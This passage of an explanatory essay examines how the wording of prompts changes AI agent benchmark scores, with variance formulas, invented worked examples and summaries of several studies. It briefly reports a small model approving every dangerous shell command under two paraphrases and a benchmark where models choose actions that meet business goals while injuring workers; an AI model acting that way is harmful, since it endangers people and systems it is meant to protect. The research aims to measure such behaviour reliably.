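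Lyu and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy on the unchanged tasks did not always lose less when the tasks were altered. When they inserted a false premise, GPT-5.6 fell by 31.1 points from 96.4%, while Claude Opus 5 fell by 16.9 points from 89.1%. A ceiling effect would have made GPT-5.6's loss look smaller, so the result is evidence that a high score does not imply general robustness. However, this test measures whether a model accepts false information, not how well it handles rewording.

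The evidence on replaced terms covers models released up to August 2026, but the evidence on rewording whole requests in standard agent benchmarks seems to stop at Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model the Princeton team tested, which was released in May.

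## What a score from a single prompt can and cannot show

Suppose the booking agent attempts 100 tasks five times each, with one wording per task, and succeeds on 70% of its attempts. With other wordings, it might have scored 66% or 74%. How much the score could have changed depends on how much wording affects the agent's chance of success on a single task, and on whether each task has its own wording or all the tasks share one template.

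### How much wording adds to the margin of error

The wording variance, *V*_w, describes how much an agent's chance of success on a task differs from one wording to another. It is the average squared distance between the chance under one wording and the average over all the wordings users might choose. The run variance, *V*_r, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result when the chance of success is *p*. With *T* tasks, *P* wordings of each task and *K* runs of each wording, the variance of the average score follows in three steps:

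1. Averaging *K* runs of one wording divides *V*_r by *K*. It leaves *V*_w unchanged, because all *K* runs use the same wording.
2. Averaging *P* independently chosen wordings divides both parts by *P*, which gives *V*_w/*P* + *V*_r/(*PK*) for one task.
3. Averaging *T* tasks, each with its own wordings, divides both parts by *T*.

The result is

Variance of the score = *V*_w/(*TP*) + *V*_r/(*TPK*)

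and the standard error is its square root. The formula treats the set of tasks as fixed. A claim about other tasks needs a further term, the variance in difficulty between tasks divided by *T*, which neither more wordings nor more runs reduce.

For an invented example, take *T* = 100, *V*_w = 0.04 and *V*_r = 0.10. A wording variance of 0.04 means that the agent's chance of success on a task is typically 20 points above or below its average for that task, depending on the phrasing. A run variance of 0.10 means that two identical runs disagree on 20% of tasks, close to the figure estimated earlier for coding agents. With five runs per task, a researcher could repeat one wording five times or run five wordings once each:

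| | One wording, five runs | Five wordings, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from wording | 0.04/100 = 0.00040 | 0.04/500 = 0.00008 |
| Variance from runs | 0.10/500 = 0.00020 | 0.10/500 = 0.00020 |
| Total variance | 0.00060 | 0.00028 |
| Standard error | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |

Both designs take 500 runs, but the second narrows the 95% margin of error from about ±4.8 points to ±3.3. Repeating the single wording a thousand times would reduce the standard error only to 2.0 points, because the error due to wording would remain.

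### When every task shares the same template

The scaffold may put the same paragraph before every request in the benchmark, telling the agent how to call its tools and when to stop. A clumsy phrase that confuses the agent can affect all 100 tasks if it is in this shared paragraph, but only one task if it is in a single customer's request.

A shared template adds a shift that raises or lowers the agent's chance of success across all the tasks together. If *V*_s is the variance of that shift from one template to another, then

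Variance of the score = *V*_s/*P* + *V*_w/(*TP*) + *V*_r/(*TPK*)

The new term has no *T* in it. With separate wordings, a lucky phrase on one task tends to cancel an unlucky one on another, and more tasks make the cancelling more complete. A shared template has the same luck on every task, so adding tasks only repeats the error. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 3 points (*V*_s = 0.0009) and the other values stay as they were. The standard errors are then:

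| Design | Separate wordings | Shared template |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one wording, five runs | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 tasks, five wordings, one run each | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 tasks, one wording, five runs | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 tasks, five wordings, one run each | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The usual error bar on a benchmark score does not reflect a wording effect that shifts every task equally, because researchers often calculate the error bar from how much results vary between tasks. It does reflect the chance effects of each task's own wording, which contribute to that variation. Real agent benchmarks probably fall between these two cases, since people write the requests one by one, but often in the same style and for the same scaffold.

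The best-known evidence on shared templates comes from *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which argued for reporting results from several prompts. The researchers tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, such as naming a word that doesn't contain a given letter. Most benchmarks at the time used one instruction template per task, though LMENTRY, one of the three benchmarks in the study, already averaged over three templates. For 25 of the tasks, the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write more than 200 new templates per task on average, and a team member removed the faulty ones. They then tested each remaining template on 100 examples of its task.

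Small edits to a template could change a model's overall score. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Model rankings were strongly consistent across templates on only two of the 25 tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one template and ninth under another, but this was an extreme case, the most divergent of a great many template pairs.

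These results don't transfer directly to current agents. The models in the main experiment had at most 15 billion parameters and answered in one step. Many tasks were scored by exact match, which Hua and colleagues later showed can exaggerate differences between prompts.

The formula may also help explain why Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording multiple-choice questions barely changed rankings. They reworded thousands of questions separately, so the chance effects of wording could mostly cancel out, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues applied each template to all 100 examples. This explanation is only partial, because the two studies also differ in their models and scoring.

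### Three questions that one score cannot answer equally well

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize a model's scores on several prompts depends on who will use the summary. A developer of language models may care how well a model does across many phrasings. A company building one product can choose its own instruction, so it may prefer to compare models by the score each gets with its best prompt.

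An agent's success rate for its users is an average over the wordings they would type, and a benchmark's wording is not a random sample of those. Yao and colleagues revised their instructions until they saw no ambiguity left, and few customers word their requests that carefully. In the Princeton tests, the typical model lost about an eighth of its successes when requests read like casual typing. At that rate, a benchmark score of 70% would correspond to about 61% for users who type casually. More runs of the original wording would estimate the 70% more precisely but would not reduce the nine-point gap.

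A score from a single prompt can miss a wording under which the agent usually fails. Suppose the agent books a certain flight 90% of the time under four wordings and 30% of the time under a fifth. The average is 78%, and a benchmark that picks one of the five at random has a four in five chance of missing the bad one. Testing all five once isn't enough to identify it, because the agent would fail under at least one of the four good wordings about a third of the time. Repeated runs of each wording would help, but an untested wording could still be worse.

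In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) asked a model which risks an AI system poses to different groups of people. They kept a risk for a group only if it appeared under every paraphrase that produced any risks at all. They acknowledge that this rule is very strict. It also becomes harder to satisfy with each added paraphrase, partly because the model may omit a risk by chance each time.

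**Which of two agents is better?** A single prompt is best suited to this question, because both agents receive the same text. If a phrasing makes a task harder for both, subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the effect, and all of it if the agents respond identically to wording. If their responses are unrelated, the difference between the scores carries the wording variance of both agents added together.

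In the invented example, if two such unrelated agents were each run five times with one wording, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 3.5 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be luck. Running five wordings once each lowers that threshold to just under 5 points. Sclar and colleagues found that knowing which of two formats worked better for one model did little to predict which would work better for another, so it seems unwise to expect the effects of layout to largely cancel when two agents are compared. A 20-point lead on one prompt is still good evidence that an agent is better, but a 3-point lead is not. In the household tasks, rewording the prompt has erased or reversed small leads.

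### Whether agent leaderboards report several wordings

Most agent benchmarks still seem to report results for only one wording of each task. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) states that existing agent benchmarks measure completion rates and accuracy but not whether agents stay reliable when the input changes. Princeton University's reliability tracker is an exception, since it gives each model a separate score for paraphrased requests. The pass^k measure of Yao and colleagues also covers some variation in wording, but it does not separate the effect of wording from that of chance.

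Raj and colleagues tested two agents, GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold. They took requests from benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified and paraphrased them, translated them into another language and back, or inserted irrelevant text. Roughly 75 to 90% of the pairs of versions they compared had the same pass-or-fail outcome. In a separate test on 50 of the coding tasks, they paraphrased each instruction three, six or ten times in succession, and success declined gradually as the number of paraphrases increased. The decline could be due to unfamiliar wording or to small changes in meaning that accumulated.

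Agreement of 75 to 90% means that 10 to 25% of outcomes differed, which is about what reruns of the same instruction can produce on coding tasks. The study's significance test for outcomes can't show whether wording caused the differences, because it checks whether agreement is perfect. An agent whose results vary from run to run will fail that test even if wording has no effect. A leaderboard that used this measure would need to show the agreement between identical runs next to it.

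The same figures give a rough check on the invented example. In the example, the outcomes under two different wordings differ on 2(*V*_w + *V*_r) of tasks, which is 28% for the values above. The example is therefore a little noisier than these agents were, so it may overstate the benefit of testing them with extra wordings.

### Three tests that their authors reworded

Some researchers check whether their own conclusions depend on the prompt. Three such checks had very different results.

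In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested whether seven small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, could take over minor decisions inside an agent's scaffold. The four jobs were approving shell commands, finding relevant memories, deciding what to store in memory, and selecting a tool. To pass, a model had to match a simple method that uses no language model, and its whole margin of error had to lie on the passing side of that threshold. They fixed one prompt per job, then repeated every test with three neutral paraphrases, which gave 112 combinations of job, model and phrasing.

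None of the 112 passed, so the verdict did not change, but some of the scores changed a lot. Llama-3.2-1B selected the right tool 91.3% of the time under one wording and 55.1% under another. With 600 requests in the test, sampling error accounts for only a few points of that difference. All the requests shared the prompt as a template, and the test shows how large the term without *T* can be for a very small model.

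A model with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly approved 1.2% of dangerous commands under the original prompt and all of them under two of the paraphrases. It hadn't learned to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, since it refused nearly every command under one wording and approved every command under another.

The verdict stayed the same under both wordings partly because the threshold for selecting tools was as high as Llama-3.2-1B's best score. With a threshold of 70%, the model would have passed under one wording and failed under the other. The tests also measured single decisions, so the differences in score may not carry over to long tasks.

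*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller changes in a test of conduct. The models play a manager who must choose between an action that meets a business goal but harms people and a safe action that misses the goal. In one scenario, the harmful action speeds up a harvest but causes minor injuries to farm workers. GPT-4o paraphrased only the statement of the goal, and the team checked a sample of the paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of safe choices rose from 56% to 61%. None of the other changes, across four models and two measures, was much above 1 point.

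The formula predicts small changes in the average here because each of the 1,428 scenarios involving harm to people describes its own goal. With the variances of the invented example, two versions of the test would typically differ by about 1.4 points even if 28% of the individual choices flipped. The stable averages therefore don't show that the models made the same choices. Gemini's 5-point change is too large to come from independent random variation of that size. GPT-4o's paraphrases may have had something in common, such as a milder tone, that made Gemini more cautious.

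Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, also measured behavior, but with agents that take many steps. They put agents in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, and gave them instructions as open as "Do what you want." They recorded whether an agent wrote anything or set itself a task, and whether the files it wrote matched the records. To test the effect of wording, they gave two small models four rephrased instructions in each of four folders and ran each combination ten times.

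Llama 3.1 8B produced something in 30 to 100% of runs, depending on the phrasing and the folder. In the education folder, 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's runs under the original wording contained a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with none under one paraphrase and all under another. The kind of output varied less than these rates. Whenever Llama wrote files, they were all empty or generic, while the few files that Qwen wrote agreed with the records.

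A repeat of the original prompt makes it harder to tell how much the paraphrases mattered. In the city-government folder, Llama produced something in 8 of 15 runs (53%) with the original prompt, and two paraphrases gave 80% and 100%. When the original prompt was run again with the same random seeds, Llama produced something in all 15 runs, so the paraphrases may not explain the whole increase. The difference between 8 and 15 runs is unlikely to be chance alone, so something else may have changed between the two sessions, such as the way the provider ran the model.

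Neither study of conduct checks whether the agent completed a task. The two studies show how much a behaviour can depend on phrasing, but they provide little evidence of how much a success rate would.

### The case for a fixed prompt, and the reply

Testing more prompts costs more money. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main experiment partly because running all of it on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars. A fixed prompt also keeps scores comparable, since anyone can test next year's model on the same text. Hu and Ramachandran warn that a researcher who picks the best-scoring of several prompts is measuring the search for a good prompt as well as the model.

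Developers can add that they tune their prompts before release. If a company has spent weeks improving its instructions and will use that exact text, its agent's average score across phrasings that nobody will use is irrelevant.

Fixing the prompts in advance answers the objection about choosing the best prompt, and a benchmark can fix five as easily as one. Scores stay comparable if it publishes all five, runs every agent on each, and reports the average and the range. Using a single public wording also has the drawback that developers may train on it. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues in which models did better on instructions they had seen in training than on paraphrases written by people.

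More wordings need not mean more runs either, if they replace repeats. The remaining cost is writing the paraphrases and checking that they ask for the same thing. If preparing one wording costs *c*_w and one run costs *c*_r, the smallest standard error for a given budget comes from running each wording about

*K* = √[(*c*_w/*c*_r) × (*V*_r/*V*_w)]

times. The agents tested by Kozachek and Srivastava cost about $0.05 per run. If a person paid $30 an hour needs one minute to check a paraphrase, that check costs as much as ten runs. With the variances of the invented example, the best number of runs per wording is then √(10 × 2.5) = 5. For an agent that costs several dollars per run, checking is cheap by comparison, and nearly every run should use a new wording. A few wordings should still have repeats, to separate wording from chance.

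Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that their automatic paraphrases didn't need manual verification, although 10% of those for one benchmark and about 16% for another were faulty. Skipping the check would save money, but agent tasks probably leave less room for such errors, since a paraphrase that drops a date or payment card changes the task.

The argument from tuning applies only to text the developer controls. The airline can tune the paragraph that tells the booking agent about its tools and policies, so it is reasonable to test that paragraph with one fixed wording. But the airline can't control whether Dana asks for a "nonstop" flight or one "without stops", so a test of the agent should still vary the customer's request.
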